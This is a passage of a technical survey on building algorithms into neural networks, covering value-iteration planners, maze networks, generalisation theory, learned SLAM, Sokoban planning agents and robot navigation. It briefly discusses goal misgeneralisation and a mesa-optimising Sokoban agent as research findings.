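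The agent turns its current state into a list of numbers. A learned transition model predicts the list that each action would lead to, then repeats this for each predicted list, up to four moves ahead. The fixed network passes information back through the resulting tree as value iteration would, and a final layer picks an action. Unlike the value iteration networks described earlier, XLVIN needs no map, because it builds its own small set of future states.

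Deac and colleagues compared it with PPO, a standard trial-and-error method without a planner, and with ATreeC, which builds the same kind of tree but predicts a single reward and value for each state and runs the exact calculation on them. All three had the same settings otherwise and very little data:

| Task | Recorded attempts | PPO | ATreeC | XLVIN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole | 10 | 104.6 | 117.1 | 199.2 |
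| Swinging up a two-part arm | 100 | −500 | −500 | −353.1 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 100 | −200 | −200 | −185.6 |
| Landing a spacecraft | 250 | 90.5 | 84.0 | 99.3 |

XLVIN almost reached the pole task's maximum score of 200. The scores of −500 and −200 are the lowest possible, so the other two agents had learned nothing useful on those tasks. XLVIN had learned something, but it was still far from doing them well, and its result on the arm varied by about 120 points between runs. On four Atari video games, XLVIN learned faster than PPO over the first million steps, although PPO caught up on one of them.

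A direct test supports the bottleneck argument. Random errors were added to the inputs of both exact value iteration and the imitation. With no errors, exact value iteration always chose the best action and the imitation sometimes did not. As the errors grew, the imitation soon became more accurate than exact value iteration. Its advantage therefore depends on the inputs being poor.

XLVIN plans only a few steps ahead and works only with a limited number of discrete actions, because its planning tree grows exponentially with depth.

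### Mazes and the wrong goal

The networks in the CLRS benchmark see an algorithm's intermediate steps. Other researchers show a network only the solutions and build in only the assumption that repeating the same layer many times should solve the problem. *On Logical Extrapolation for Mazes with Recurrent and Implicit Networks* (Knutson, Chyba Rabeendran et al., AAAI 2026) examined what two such networks had learned.

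DT-Net applies its layer a chosen number of times, and PI-Net repeats its layer until the result settles at a fixed point. Both were trained on 9×9 mazes that had no loops and started at a dead end. Knutson and colleagues tested them on 100 mazes of each size up to 99×99. With 3,000 iterations, DT-Net solved every maze. PI-Net solved almost all the smaller mazes but got worse above 59×59.

When the start could have more than one open neighbour, accuracy on 9×9 mazes fell from 100% to 72% for DT-Net and to 94% for PI-Net. When the mazes contained loops, the accuracy of both networks collapsed, and more iterations did not help.

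DT-Net fails on mazes with loops because it behaves like a well-known algorithm that repeatedly fills in dead ends until only one path is left. No part of a loop is a dead end, so the algorithm leaves the whole loop in its answer. Knutson and colleagues ran this algorithm on 143,000 mazes, with and without loops, and DT-Net's output was identical in 98.8% of them, including many where the algorithm gives a wrong answer.

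In a maze without loops, the shortest path and the cells left after filling in the dead ends are the same. The training data therefore fit both goals equally well, and DT-Net had learned to fill in dead ends rather than to find the shortest path. The researchers suggest that this is a case of goal misgeneralisation, in which a trained system stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal its designers did not intend.

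DT-Net does not match the algorithm exactly. Filling in dead ends still works when the start has several open neighbours, but DT-Net often failed on those mazes.

Including even a few mazes with loops in the 9×9 training set sharply raised accuracy on such mazes. However, the retrained networks did worse on larger mazes, and the researchers could not match their behaviour to any known algorithm.

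DT-Net's internal state also rarely settled to a fixed point. In 79% of the 9×9 mazes and all of the 39×39 ones, it ended up alternating between two points, although the solution the network output was correct. In these cases, a program that runs until the state stops changing would never finish, and implicit differentiation, which requires a fixed point, would not apply.

A network with Dijkstra's algorithm built in can predict the wrong weight for a tile, but it cannot learn a different objective, because its solver always computes the path with the lowest total weight. Designers have to test a learned algorithm for this error, and they can test only the variations they think of.

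### From benchmarks to practical use

Relaxed sorting is the closest to practical use, because it runs only during training and the trained network is an ordinary one. It also suits the common case where people can rank things more easily than score them. Image classifiers are usually meant to rank the correct label first or among the top five, and Petersen's thesis uses relaxed sorting to train for several such goals at once. The main obstacle is the extra computation that relaxation requires. Petersen and colleagues could train their relaxed three-dimensional renderer on only two images at a time, whereas earlier specialised renderers had used 64.

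SATNet remains a research method for puzzles. If the rules are known, an ordinary solver gives exact answers. If labels for the input pictures exist, Chang and colleagues point out that it may be better to train the digit reader separately. Topan and colleagues add that other, non-differentiable programs learn logical rules better than SATNet. In the remaining case, where both the rules and the meaning of the inputs are unknown, the original SATNet layer fails.

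Neural algorithmic reasoning has a similar gap. A network that sorts numbers with 90% accuracy isn't useful for clean inputs, because a system can call the exact program as a tool. A network that imitates an algorithm is worth having only for messy inputs, where the exact algorithm would receive bad numbers. Veličković and Blundell say the approach has already helped in reinforcement learning and genome assembly. XLVIN, their reinforcement learning example, has been shown to work only on simulated control tasks and video games.

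## Why the constraint helps and when it hurts

A network that repeats one step of a known algorithm has few weights to learn, and it can learn only versions of that algorithm. Learning theory explains part of the gains in the earlier experiments and predicts what happens when the algorithm's assumptions are false.

### Counting the weights

Take a value iteration network for a robot with four actions, where each action has a 3×3 kernel. The table counts the weights that describe how the robot moves, leaving out the network that produces the rewards:

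| Design | Transition weights |
|---|---|
| One kernel per action, shared by all cells and all iterations | 4 × 9 = 36 |
| Kernels computed from the map around each cell, as in DT-VIN | 9 × 36 = 324 |
| Separate kernels in each of K layers | 36K, or 720 for 20 layers |
| A free choice of kernel for every cell of one 15×15 map | 8,100 |

The first two counts don't depend on the map's size or the number of iterations. The last design also represents only one map, so it would have to be trained again for a new building.

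In *How Many Samples are Needed to Estimate a Convolutional or Recurrent Neural Network?*, Du, Wang and colleagues (2018) calculated how much data such sharing saves. In their simplest case, a filter with m weights slides along an input of d numbers, and the network adds up the results. To reach an average error of ε, this network needs about m/ε² examples, while a fully connected network needs about d/ε². With 9 weights and 900 inputs, the fully connected network needs about 100 times as many examples. The shared filter needs fewer because the sum is a linear function of its m weights, so learning them is a regression with m unknowns instead of d. They also proved that no other method can do much better.

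They found a similar saving for a recurrent network without nonlinearities, which needs roughly dr/ε² examples if it carries r numbers from step to step. A feedforward network that reads the whole sequence at once has Ld inputs for a sequence of length L, and L is usually much larger than r. All these results assume that a network of exactly this form generated the labels, apart from random noise, so they show how much a constraint helps when it is correct.

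### A generalisation bound

A computer usually stores a weight in 32 bits, so a network with p weights can represent at most 2³²ᵖ different functions. Let |H| be the number of functions and n the number of training examples, drawn at random. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the set satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln|H| + ln(1/δ))/(2n))

where the error is the share of wrong answers. With 10,000 examples and δ = 0.05, the square root is 0.20 for 36 weights, 0.60 for 324 and 0.89 for 720. Above about 900 weights it exceeds 1, and the bound no longer rules anything out. Even a small reward network has more weights than that.

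Real networks do far better than such bounds guarantee. According to *Norm-based Generalization Bounds for Compositionally Sparse Neural Networks* (2023), bounds that count the weights of convolutional networks are typically too loose by several orders of magnitude. Other bounds depend on the size of the weights instead of their number. Ledent, Mustafa and colleagues derived one in *Norm-based generalisation bounds for multi-class convolutional neural networks* (2019) that counts each filter once, however many times the network applies it.

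The bound limits only the gap between training error and true error, so both errors can still be high. It covers new examples from the same source as the training data, not larger mazes or a robot that drives differently. It also does not guarantee that gradient descent will find a good function.

Large networks often generalise well although they have far more weights than examples. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, argues that older theory can explain this, and recommends combining a flexible hypothesis space with a soft preference for simple solutions that fit the data. In the version of the bound for this case, ln(1/P(h)) replaces ln|H|, where P(h) is the probability assigned to a function h before training. A huge network can therefore have a tight bound as long as training ends at a function with a high P(h). An algorithmic prior replaces the soft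 preference with a hard constraint, giving zero probability to every function outside the algorithm's form.

### Algorithmic alignment

Size cannot be the whole explanation, because networks that can represent the same functions still differ in how well they learn them. Xu, Li and colleagues (2019), in *What Can Neural Networks Reason About?*, trace the difference to how closely a network's structure matches a correct algorithm. Their main example is the Bellman-Ford algorithm for shortest paths, which repeats one update for every node u:

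distanceₖ(u) = minᵥ [distanceₖ₋₁(v) + cost(v, u)]

A graph neural network already loops over the nodes in repeated rounds, so it only has to learn a simple update, whereas a single fully connected network has to learn the entire loop.

The formal definition starts from a target function g and a network with n modules. Choose functions f₁ to fₙ such that the network would compute g exactly if each module computed its own f. Let C(fᵢ) be the number of examples that module i needs to learn fᵢ to a given accuracy and reliability. The network aligns with g at the value M if

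n · maxᵢ C(fᵢ) ≤ M

A smaller M means better alignment. If a graph network has two modules and each can learn its step from 1,000 examples, M is 2,000. If a single module has to learn the whole loop and needs 50,000 examples to do it, M is 50,000.

The main theorem states that about M examples are enough to learn g, under three assumptions:

- **Stability.** A small change in the training inputs changes a learned module by at most a proportional amount.
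- **Sequential training.** The modules train one after another, and each receives the correct outputs for its own step.
- **Smoothness.** A small change in a learned module's input changes its output by at most a proportional amount.

The most restrictive assumption is sequential training, meaning separate training with labels for every intermediate step. Most networks in the earlier sections train end to end, a case that Xu and colleagues leave to future work. The theorem also gives only an upper limit on the number of examples needed. For one function of all pairs among ℓ objects, this limit is on the order of ℓ² times higher for a fully connected network than for a graph network, but that doesn't prove the fully connected network needs that many more examples.

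Their experiments also support the idea for end-to-end training. In one, networks had to predict the cost of reaching and defeating a monster by the cheapest path, without being told the cost function. The researchers first tuned every network until it fitted its training data perfectly, so failed training could not explain differences on new data. Doubling the data from 40,000 to 80,000 examples raised the accuracy of a graph network with four rounds by 23%, compared with 0.2% for Deep Sets, which processes each object alone and adds up the results.

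A simpler task shows the same effect with a single network design. Given a list of treasures, a fully connected network had to output the difference between the highest and lowest values. It was right 9% of the time. When the researchers sorted the treasures by value beforehand, it was always right, because it only had to learn a subtraction.

Good alignment makes an algorithm easier to learn, but the network may still learn something else. *Mind The Gap* (2025) compares trained graph networks with versions whose weights the researchers derived from the algorithm. It suggests that trained networks may not execute Bellman-Ford faithfully, partly because they track the total distance along a path poorly. *Graph neural networks extrapolate out-of-distribution for shortest paths* (2025) proves that an aligned network extrapolates to graphs of any size if training also pushes most of its weights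 to zero. If some training error remains, the error on other graphs is at most proportional to it.

### Convergence and stability

Many of the built-in algorithms are solvers that run for a limited number of steps. *Understanding Deep Architectures with Reasoning Layer* (Chen, Reisinger et al., 2020) studies a model in which a network turns an input x into a matrix Q, and an algorithm for minimising ½yᵀQy + bᵀy then runs for k steps. The labels are exact minimisers for an unknown true matrix.

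A version with one variable shows the main effects. Let b = −1 and let the true Q be 1, so the correct answer is 1/Q = 1. The layer runs gradient descent from zero with a step size of 0.5, and training picks the Q that makes the answer after k steps equal to 1:

| Steps | Learned Q | Change in the answer per unit of error in Q, near Q = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.76 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.69 |
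| 5 | 0.96 | 0.81 |
| Converged | 1 | 1 |

With few steps, training has to distort Q to get the right answer, much as the puddle robot's planner needed a false motion model. With more steps, the right answer is possible only with a nearly correct Q, so the algorithm restricts the network in front of it more tightly. Chen and colleagues proved this link between fast convergence and an accurate Q, and also observed it in their experiments. But the last column grows too. A solver that has nearly converged passes errors in Q on to the answer almost in full, which makes the layer less stable.

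Their bound on the generalisation gap contains both quantities, and which one matters more depends on the size of the network that produces Q. If the network is about the right size for the task, more algorithm steps improve both the fit and the generalisation. If it is much too large or too small, stability dominates the bound, and more steps improve the fit but widen the gap. The measured gaps followed this pattern for three network sizes and in a test on removing noise from photographs. The best algorithm also depends on which case applies, because an algorithm that converges faster is necessarily less stable.

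When Chen and colleagues replaced the solver with a general recurrent network, the network fitted the training data better and generalised worse. Such a network can imitate gradient descent, but its steps are not guaranteed to approach the minimum. The theory covers only unconstrained quadratic problems and assumes that minimisation is the right thing to do.

### When an assumption is false

A false assumption adds bias, which more data do not remove. In linear regression, estimating p weights from n examples with noise variance σ² adds about σ²p/n to the squared error. A constraint that excludes the true function adds a further fixed amount. Suppose σ² is 1, a constrained design has 36 weights and a fixed error of 0.01, and a free design has 720 weights and no fixed error. With 10,000 examples, the extra error is 0.014 for the constrained design and 0.072 for the free one. With a million,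 it is 0.010 and 0.0007. The free design has the lower error only above about 68,000 examples, so with little data even a false assumption can be the better choice.

**Independent noise.** A Bayes filter assumes that, once the robot's position is known, the errors in successive images are independent. Suppose a robot stands still in corridor A, and glare makes every image fit corridor B twice as well. After ten images, the filter rates B 2¹⁰ = 1,024 times as likely as A, although ten almost identical images contain little more information than one. Training could lower the ratio to 1.07 per image, which gives a total of about 2 after ten, but the filter would then make too little use of images taken while the robot is moving, which are separate pieces of evidence. More training data would not help, because a measurement model that sees only the current image cannot tell whether the robot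 is moving.

Value iteration assumes a fully observed state, so a planner based on it assigns no value to reading a sign that would tell the robot where it is. Training can attach a reward to the cell with the sign, but that reward applies on every visit, even when the robot is already sure of its position.

The original value iteration network has trouble with walls because it assumes that transitions are the same everywhere. Wang and colleagues point out that the general 2016 design allowed kernels that depend on the map, but Tamar and colleagues implemented a fixed one. On 35×35 mazes, the network's success rate fell to zero once a path took more than 60 steps. DT-VIN's larger hypothesis space was better because its 288 additional weights removed this false assumption.

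### Testing whether the prior is right

One can test whether a constraint is false by training a constrained network and a general one on growing amounts of data and dividing the constrained network's error by the general network's. If the constraint is false, the ratio should rise and eventually pass 1, because only the general network can keep improving.

The particle filter passed this test against the LSTM, since the ratio mostly fell as the training set grew. Jonschkowski and colleagues noticed that the ratio might have risen slightly at the end, but the data axis was logarithmic, so closing the gap would have taken an enormous amount of data.

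The test covers 16 to 1,000 journeys, so it shows only that any bias was small compared with the errors the LSTM still made at 1,000. The simulator also favoured the filter because the noise was purely random and nothing in the maze changed, so the independence assumption was almost guaranteed to hold. A real building with glare and moving people would be a harder test.

The same test gives the opposite result for the original value iteration network. In the 15×15 mazes of Lee and colleagues, its error was about 4 times that of the gated network with 10,000 training mazes, 8 times with 25,000 and 27 times with 100,000. The last ratio is imprecise because the gated network's error had fallen to 0.1%. The rising ratio suggests that the original network has an error that more data removes only slowly, if at all, although the difference in percentage points, which Lee and colleagues used to compare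 the networks, shrinks with more data.

### A wrong constraint or failed training

Such an error can occur because the hypothesis space contains no better function, or because gradient descent fails to find one. The original value iteration network showed signs of both, but overfitting was not the problem. With 100,000 mazes and 20 iterations, it found shortest paths from 93.1% of positions in its training mazes and 94.3% in new ones. The gated network scored 99.7% on both. A generalisation bound limits only the gap in accuracy between training mazes and new ones, so it does not explain the original network's errors.

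One way to separate the two sources is to find a function that the network can represent and check whether training does at least as well. The version with a separate kernel for each cell failed this check, since it can represent exact value iteration but did much worse. The two effects are closely connected, however. The softmax in DT-VIN narrows the hypothesis space to kernels that are true probabilities, but its main benefit was that training stopped diverging.

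Weight sharing shrinks the hypothesis space and also adds up the gradients from all K iterations in the same few weights. Tamar and colleagues' experiment with separate weights in each layer therefore cannot show how much of the gain came from each effect. Comparisons like those of Xu and colleagues, in which every network first fits its training data, are more informative.

### One repeated step or a view of the whole sequence

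Sharing one step across time has another effect when sequences are longer than those in training. A recurrent network reads each input once and has to update its memory then. A transformer, the design behind large language models, has no such memory. At every position it can use an operation called attention to read everything before it and compute the answer afresh.

Ebrahimi, Defferrard and colleagues (2026), in *On the "Induction Bias" in Sequence Models*, compared the two designs in more than 200,000 training runs. Their main task was to add a sequence of numbers modulo m, which means keeping only the remainder after division by m. For m = 5 and the sequence 2, 1, 0, 3, 4, the running totals are 2, 3, 3, 1 and 0. They gave the networks three kinds of training signal:

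- **Outcome only:** the final total, 0.
- **Chain of thought:** the network reads the whole sequence, then writes out all the running totals.
- **Aligned chain of thought:** the network outputs each running total as soon as it reads the corresponding number.

They searched for the smallest training set with which at least one of 15 runs learned the task. The table covers m = 5 and sequences of 2 to 20 numbers. The "dense" network is a recurrent network in which each input selects a matrix that multiplies the memory. The last column shows accuracy on sequences of 40 numbers after training on as much data as possible, where 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

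| Network | Training signal | Examples needed | Accuracy at double length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Chain of thought | 1,700 | 0.01 |
| Transformer | Aligned | 2 million | 0.00 |
| LSTM | Chain of thought | 68,100 | 0.00 |
| LSTM | Aligned | 80 | 1.00 |
| Dense recurrent | Chain of thought | not learned | 0.00 |
| Dense recurrent | Aligned | 10 | 1.00 |

With its best training signal, the transformer needed about 20 times as many examples as the LSTM, and it failed completely on longer sequences. The recurrent networks needed fewer examples when the training sequences were longer. With aligned signals, the LSTM needed 153 examples when sequences had up to 5 numbers and 47 when they had up to 30, because each long sequence gives more practice in the same update. With chain of thought, the transformer needed 148 examples for up to 5 numbers and 1,700 for up to 20.

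Ebrahimi and colleagues measured whether a network reuses what it learns at one length by dividing the total number of examples that separate networks need, one network per length, by the number that a single network needs for all lengths. A ratio above 1 means that the lengths help each other. The transformer with chain of thought scored 0.28, so separate networks would have needed about a quarter as much data in total. The LSTM and the dense network scored far above 1, both with aligned signals and when they saw only the final total. The networks that scored high were also the ones that handled longer sequences. The same pattern appeared when the networks combined rearrangements of five objects, a task where the order of the steps matters.

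Ebrahimi and colleagues call the advantage an "induction bias", after the step in a mathematical proof that carries a result from one case to the next. Recurrent networks and Bayes filters both rest on the assumption that their current state (the network's memory or the filter's belief) contains everything from the past that matters for the future.

But recurrence alone was not enough. Mamba, a widely used recurrent design whose memory update is more restricted than the dense network's, shared little between sequence lengths. The LSTM and the dense network also failed on longer sequences when they had to write the running totals after reading everything. The assumption behind recurrence is wrong for that version of the task, because a recurrent network has to store the whole sequence in a memory of fixed size, while a transformer can look back at it.

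The tests used artificial tasks and small networks trained from scratch, including transformers of at most six layers. Ebrahimi and colleagues leave open how far the results carry over to more realistic problems such as executing code or controlling a robot.

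## Large networks with no algorithm built in

Most of the networks that lost to built-in algorithms in the earlier comparisons were fairly small, such as a two-layer LSTM or an 18-layer image network. A much larger network trained on much more data might learn the structure that the algorithm supplies. Researchers have tested this in visual mapping, planning and robot navigation.

### The bitter lesson

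In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". He attributed this to the exponentially falling cost of computation. Most researchers work as if the amount of computation available were fixed, in which case building in human knowledge is one of the few ways to improve a system. But over slightly longer than a typical project, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it overtake those that rely on built-in knowledge. One of his examples is the chess program that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It relied on massive search, to the dismay of researchers who had tried to build in a human understanding of the game.

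*The Bitter Lesson* names search and learning as the two methods that scale with more computation. It also advises against building simple theories of space, objects or symmetry into AI systems. Camera geometry and the grid of a value iteration network are both theories of space, so the advice applies to many algorithmic priors.

However, search is itself an algorithm that people designed. Sutton favours fixed procedures that improve with more computation and opposes fixed content, such as rules of thumb about good chess positions. Value iteration and Dijkstra's algorithm are search procedures in this sense, and an algorithmic prior leaves most of their content to learning. But the designer still chooses which quantities the search runs over, and that choice can be wrong.

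Another reply is that cheaper computation does not produce more patient scans or more hours of driving on real roads. Simulators are an exception, because they use computation to generate data. DeLong (2025), in *HOISTED/CROSSPOST*, accepts the historical pattern but asks within what range of problems it holds. Sutton's claim is about the long run, so built-in knowledge could still give a large advantage in a product that has to work this year.

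### Geometry inside a visual mapping network

Simultaneous localisation and mapping (SLAM) means working out where a camera is while building a map of its surroundings. Many systems use bundle adjustment, which searches for the camera positions and point distances that best explain where each point appears in each image. Teed and Deng (2021), in *DROID-SLAM*, made bundle adjustment a layer in a recurrent network. The network repeats three steps:

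1. It uses the current camera positions and depths to calculate where each small patch of one image should appear in another.
2. A learned recurrent unit compares the two images around that place and outputs a corrected location and a confidence.
3. The bundle adjustment layer changes all camera positions and depths to reduce the squared distances between calculated and corrected locations, each weighted by its confidence.

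Suppose the camera moves t metres sideways, which shifts any point two metres away by 50t pixels. The learned unit finds a shift of 10 pixels for a point on a wall, with confidence 0.9, and 30 pixels for a passing cyclist, with confidence 0.1. The layer minimises

0.9(10 − 50t)² + 0.1(30 − 50t)²

and gets t = 0.24 metres. If the true value is 0.20, the gradient lowers the confidence in the cyclist. The network thus learns to distrust moving objects, although no label marks them.

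Teed and Deng trained DROID-SLAM for a week on four graphics processors, using only computer-generated video from a single camera. On real video from a small drone, its average position error was 2.2 centimetres. DeepV2D, an earlier learned system that they retrained on the same computer-generated video, had an average error of 117 centimetres. Without the step that adjusts the whole path at once, DROID-SLAM's error rose to 18.6 centimetres, so much of its accuracy came from that step. The system also worked with two cameras or a depth sensor without retraining, because the extra measurements only add terms or constraints to the optimisation problem.

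*Differentiable SLAM-net* (Karkus, Cai and Hsu, 2021) uses a particle filter instead. Each particle is a guess at the robot's whole path so far. One network turns each image into a small local map, and another scores how well that map would agree with earlier ones if the particle's path were right. The researchers tested the system on simulated robots in scanned homes. A run succeeded if the estimated final position was within 36 centimetres of the true one. With a depth camera and efficient routes, SLAM-net succeeded in 83.8% of runs, compared with 21.0% for the same algorithm with hand-written models. ORB-SLAM, a widely used conventional system, succeeded in 3.8%, because the robot took few images per second and turned quickly.

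SLAM-net's advantage over ORB-SLAM held in the conditions it was designed for, but not on KITTI, the driving dataset on which the particle filters were tested. Its error was 83.5 metres on one test drive and 15.8 on the other, against 7.6 and 8.7 for ORB-SLAM. The training data contained few turns, and SLAM-net's local maps ignore distant objects.

### Networks that output the geometry directly

A feed-forward model computes its answer in a single pass, without solving an optimisation problem for each scene. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained *VGGT*, a transformer with 1.2 billion parameters, to do this for up to hundreds of images. Its layers alternate between attention within each image and attention across all images, and it outputs camera positions and a depth for every pixel. Apart from this alternation, the design contains almost no assumptions about three-dimensional space.

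The table shows camera accuracy for ten random images per scene. The score averages over error tolerances of up to 30 degrees and is 100 if every relative camera angle is exact. None of the methods had trained on RealEstate10K.

| Method | RealEstate10K | CO3Dv2 | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional (COLMAP with learned matching) | 45.2 | 25.3 | 15 s |
| VGGSfM, trained through bundle adjustment | 78.9 | 83.4 | 10 s |
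| VGGT | 85.3 | 88.2 | 0.2 s |
| VGGT followed by bundle adjustment | 93.5 | 91.8 | 1.8 s |

VGGT beat the system with a differentiable solver and was 50 times faster, but running bundle adjustment on its output closed more than half of its remaining gap to a perfect score on RealEstate10K. Wang and colleagues also tried training through bundle adjustment. Small tests looked promising, but they left it out because it made each training step take about four times as long. They still consider it a promising way to learn from images without labels.

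VGGT needed much more training than DROID-SLAM, with nine days on 64 graphics processors and more than 15 datasets. In *VGGT-Ω*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained larger models, with up to 10 billion parameters. Increasing the training set from about 2,000 video sequences to 2 million reduced the average error of the predicted 3D points from 0.275 to 0.073. The comparison below includes *MegaSaM* (2024), an optimisation-based system built on DROID-SLAM's layer. Sintel consists of animated scenes with moving characters, and ETH3D consists of static scenes.

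| Test and largest error tolerance | MegaSaM | VGGT | VGGT-Ω, 1 billion parameters | VGGT-Ω, 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sintel, 3° | 22.5 | 15.0 | 35.5 | 40.0 |
| Sintel, 30° | 58.3 | 50.0 | 73.4 | 79.1 |
| ETH3D, 3° | 5.9 | 18.8 | 51.5 | 56.3 |

In 2025, the optimisation-based system MegaSaM still led on moving scenes under the strict tolerance. By 2026 the larger networks had overtaken it, which is broadly consistent with Sutton's argument. The test somewhat favours the networks, because each method received ten randomly chosen frames. That is close to how VGGT-Ω was trained, on sets of 1 to 24 frames, whereas MegaSaM tracks motion through continuous video.

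The algorithm still produces part of the training data. To label internet videos, the VGGT-Ω team ran COLMAP, a conventional program that repeats bundle adjustment, and discarded every reconstruction that looked unreliable. This left 0.8 million of about 40 million videos. The network then learned to give in one pass the kind of answer that COLMAP had reached by iteration.

### Optimisation after the network

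Systems published in 2026 still often finish with geometric optimisation, partly because long videos take a lot of computation and memory to process. In VGGT, every image patch attends to every other, so computation grows with the square of the number of images. It processes 100 images in 3.1 seconds, but 200 images take 8.8 seconds and 41 gigabytes of memory. VGGT-Long therefore splits a video into overlapping chunks and uses an optimiser to align them, with extra constraints where the camera returns to a known place. *VGGT-Long++* (2026) adds a separate step that optimises each chunk's scale. *UniSim-SLAM* (2026) reviews several other feed-forward SLAM systems that also keep an optimisation stage.

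*F² SLAM* (2026) integrates the two more closely. It turns the network's predictions into weighted measurements and uses them in the same bundle adjustment that handles ordinary tracking. Better evidence from other images can then outweigh a wrong prediction.

Some uses also need more accuracy than these networks provide. If a camera's focal length is 1,000 pixels, an error of one degree in its direction shifts the image by about 17 pixels, which blurs any scene model built from several views. *Benchmarking Efficient & Effective Camera Pose Estimation Strategies for Novel View Synthesis* (2026) found that VGGT-Ω gave the fastest reconstructions, but images rendered from its camera positions were very poor. Refining the output of feed-forward models with bundle adjustment gave the best results.

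Real distances are also hard to recover with a single camera, because a room and an exact half-size model of it can produce the same images. In a comparison of stereo systems, *Stereo Visual Odometry with In-the-Loop Geometric Feed-Forward Models Towards Dense Metric Mapping* (2026) had to rescale the camera paths from VGGT-SLAM 2.0, a single-camera system. DROID-SLAM can recover real distances with a second camera, because its solver accepts the known distance between the two cameras as a constraint.

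Other results from 2026 point towards purely learned systems. *LoGeR* (2026) presents a feed-forward model with a learned memory that handles videos of up to about 19,000 frames. On long sequences it did 32.5% better on average than VGGT-Long, the strongest optimisation-based method in its comparison. *FFVO* (2026) also builds long-range consistency into the network instead of correcting the path afterwards.

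Some networks fall between these positions, repeating an update step as bundle adjustment does but without its equations. *BA-T* (2026) replaces a deep stack of attention layers with a compact, repeated step modelled on how a solver passes information between cameras and points. *Deep Bundle Adjustment* (2026) learns how to update positions and depths. Like the learned reasoners that imitate Bellman-Ford, these networks repeat their steps without the guarantee that the steps reduce a known error.

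### Planning that nobody built in

Sokoban is a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019), in *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, trained agents by trial and error on levels with four boxes. Their own agent has three convolutional LSTM layers, which keep a list of numbers for every cell of the board. It runs these layers three times before each move. It also estimates future reward from the current position, but nothing in its design predicts future states or searches through them.

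| Network | Solved after 20 million steps | Solved after 1 billion steps |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated convolutional LSTM | 80% | 99% |
| Deep image network (ResNet) | 14% | 96% |
| Network with built-in simulated futures (I2A) | 21% | 84% |
| Built-in search tree (ATreeC) | 1% | 57% |
| Value iteration network | 12% | 56% |

The networks with built-in planning did worst. The value iteration network probably did poorly because it stores values for grid cells, as if a cell were the whole state. In Sokoban, the outcome of a move depends on the positions of the player and all four boxes. On an open 8×8 floor, there are 635,376 ways to place the boxes and 60 places left for the player, or about 38 million states. The researchers added learned layers before and after the planner, but these could not make up for planning over only 64 cells.

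In plain grid mazes, where the assumption is right, the value iteration network learned much faster at first. After a million steps, it solved 80% of 32×32 mazes, compared with 30% for the recurrent agent. After ten million, it solved 97% and the recurrent agent 99%. Lee and colleagues had found that a smaller network of the same general kind as the recurrent agent outperformed the value iteration network even with little data, though it learned from demonstrations instead of trial and error.

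The recurrent agent also behaved like a planner. It solved levels with up to seven boxes with little loss in performance, and it solved about 5% more medium-difficulty levels when it had to wait several steps before its first move. The extra steps gave it more computation but no new information. Its design still included some assumptions, since an LSTM without a spatial layout solved only 74% of the ordinary levels. On the hardest levels, an explicit tree search guided by a small learned network solved 94% in ten hours, while the best purely recurrent agent solved 80% in less than 48 minutes.

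*Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024) found that the agent's benefit from waiting emerged within the first 70 million training steps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) looked for plans using probes, which are small classifiers trained on the network's activations. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) then traced much of the planning procedure in the network's weights.

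They found that particular channels of the memory stand for directions. A high number at a square in a "right" channel means that a box on that square will go right. The agent builds its plan as follows:

1. It marks short path segments next to the boxes and the targets.
2. Its convolution weights extend the segments square by square, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets.
3. Obstacles produce negative numbers, which the same weights carry back along a path until the bad segment disappears.
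4. Where two directions compete at a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

When the researchers erased the stored contents of the 59 path channels, the share of solved levels dropped by 57.6%. Erasing the 37 other channels lowered it by 10.5%. They found the same mechanisms in four more agents with different starting weights. Understanding these mechanisms also let them alter the agent. It had trained on 10×10 boards, but it solved a 40×40 level after they multiplied the extension weights by 1.4.

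The procedure resembles value iteration in that a small set of weights carries information from cell to cell, but it searches from both ends and keeps routes instead of values. Each extra move lowers the training reward, but the numbers in the path channels do not fall with distance. The agent usually prefers short paths because they connect first, and the researchers could use this to make it choose the longer of two paths. They call the agent a mesa-optimiser, a trained system that itself searches for ways to reach a goal, and judge the mismatch between its search and the training reward harmless in this case.

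### Robots without maps or planners

SLAM-net was also entered in a navigation challenge where a simulated robot has to reach a given point in an unfamiliar home without a position sensor. Combined with a conventional path planner, it succeeded in 64.5% of trials, compared with 37.3% for the next-best entry. *Is Mapping Necessary for Realistic PointGoal Navigation?* (Partsey, Wijmans and colleagues, 2022) reports an agent that succeeded in 94% of trials on this kind of task without a map or a planner.

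Their system has two networks. The first, an LSTM with an image encoder, chooses the moves and was trained for 5 billion simulated steps. It succeeded in 99.8% of trials when given its exact position, so the remaining problem was localisation. The second network therefore estimates how far the robot moved between two images. Increasing its training set from 0.5 million to 5 million image pairs raised the success rate by 16 percentage points.

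This result supports Sutton's argument, because a simulator used computation to generate experience, and the extra experience replaced the filter and the planner. SLAM-net may not have needed much less data for localisation. It trained on 36,000 journeys, which would contain about 5 million images if they averaged 152 images each, as similar test journeys did. But its planner needed no training, whereas the LSTM needed 5 billion training steps. The system without a map also keeps a hand-written geometric formula, which updates the direction and distance to the goal from the estimated movement after every move.

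Robots that handle objects increasingly use vision-language-action models. These are large networks, usually pretrained on images and text, that take in camera images and a written instruction and output a short sequence of movements. The standard design has no built-in belief over hidden states or search over future actions, so the network must learn whatever it needs of both from recorded demonstrations. Pretrained parts can still supply knowledge of geometry. *Robotic Manipulation is Vision-to-Geometry Mapping* (2026) uses VGGT as the perception system of a manipulation model, and the VGGT-Ω team found that their network's internal scene summaries improve vision-language-action models.

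Conventional control usually remains beneath the network. The network outputs target positions, and a feedback controller converts them into motor torques many times between two outputs. For one joint, a common rule is

torque = k · (target angle − current angle) − d · (angular speed)

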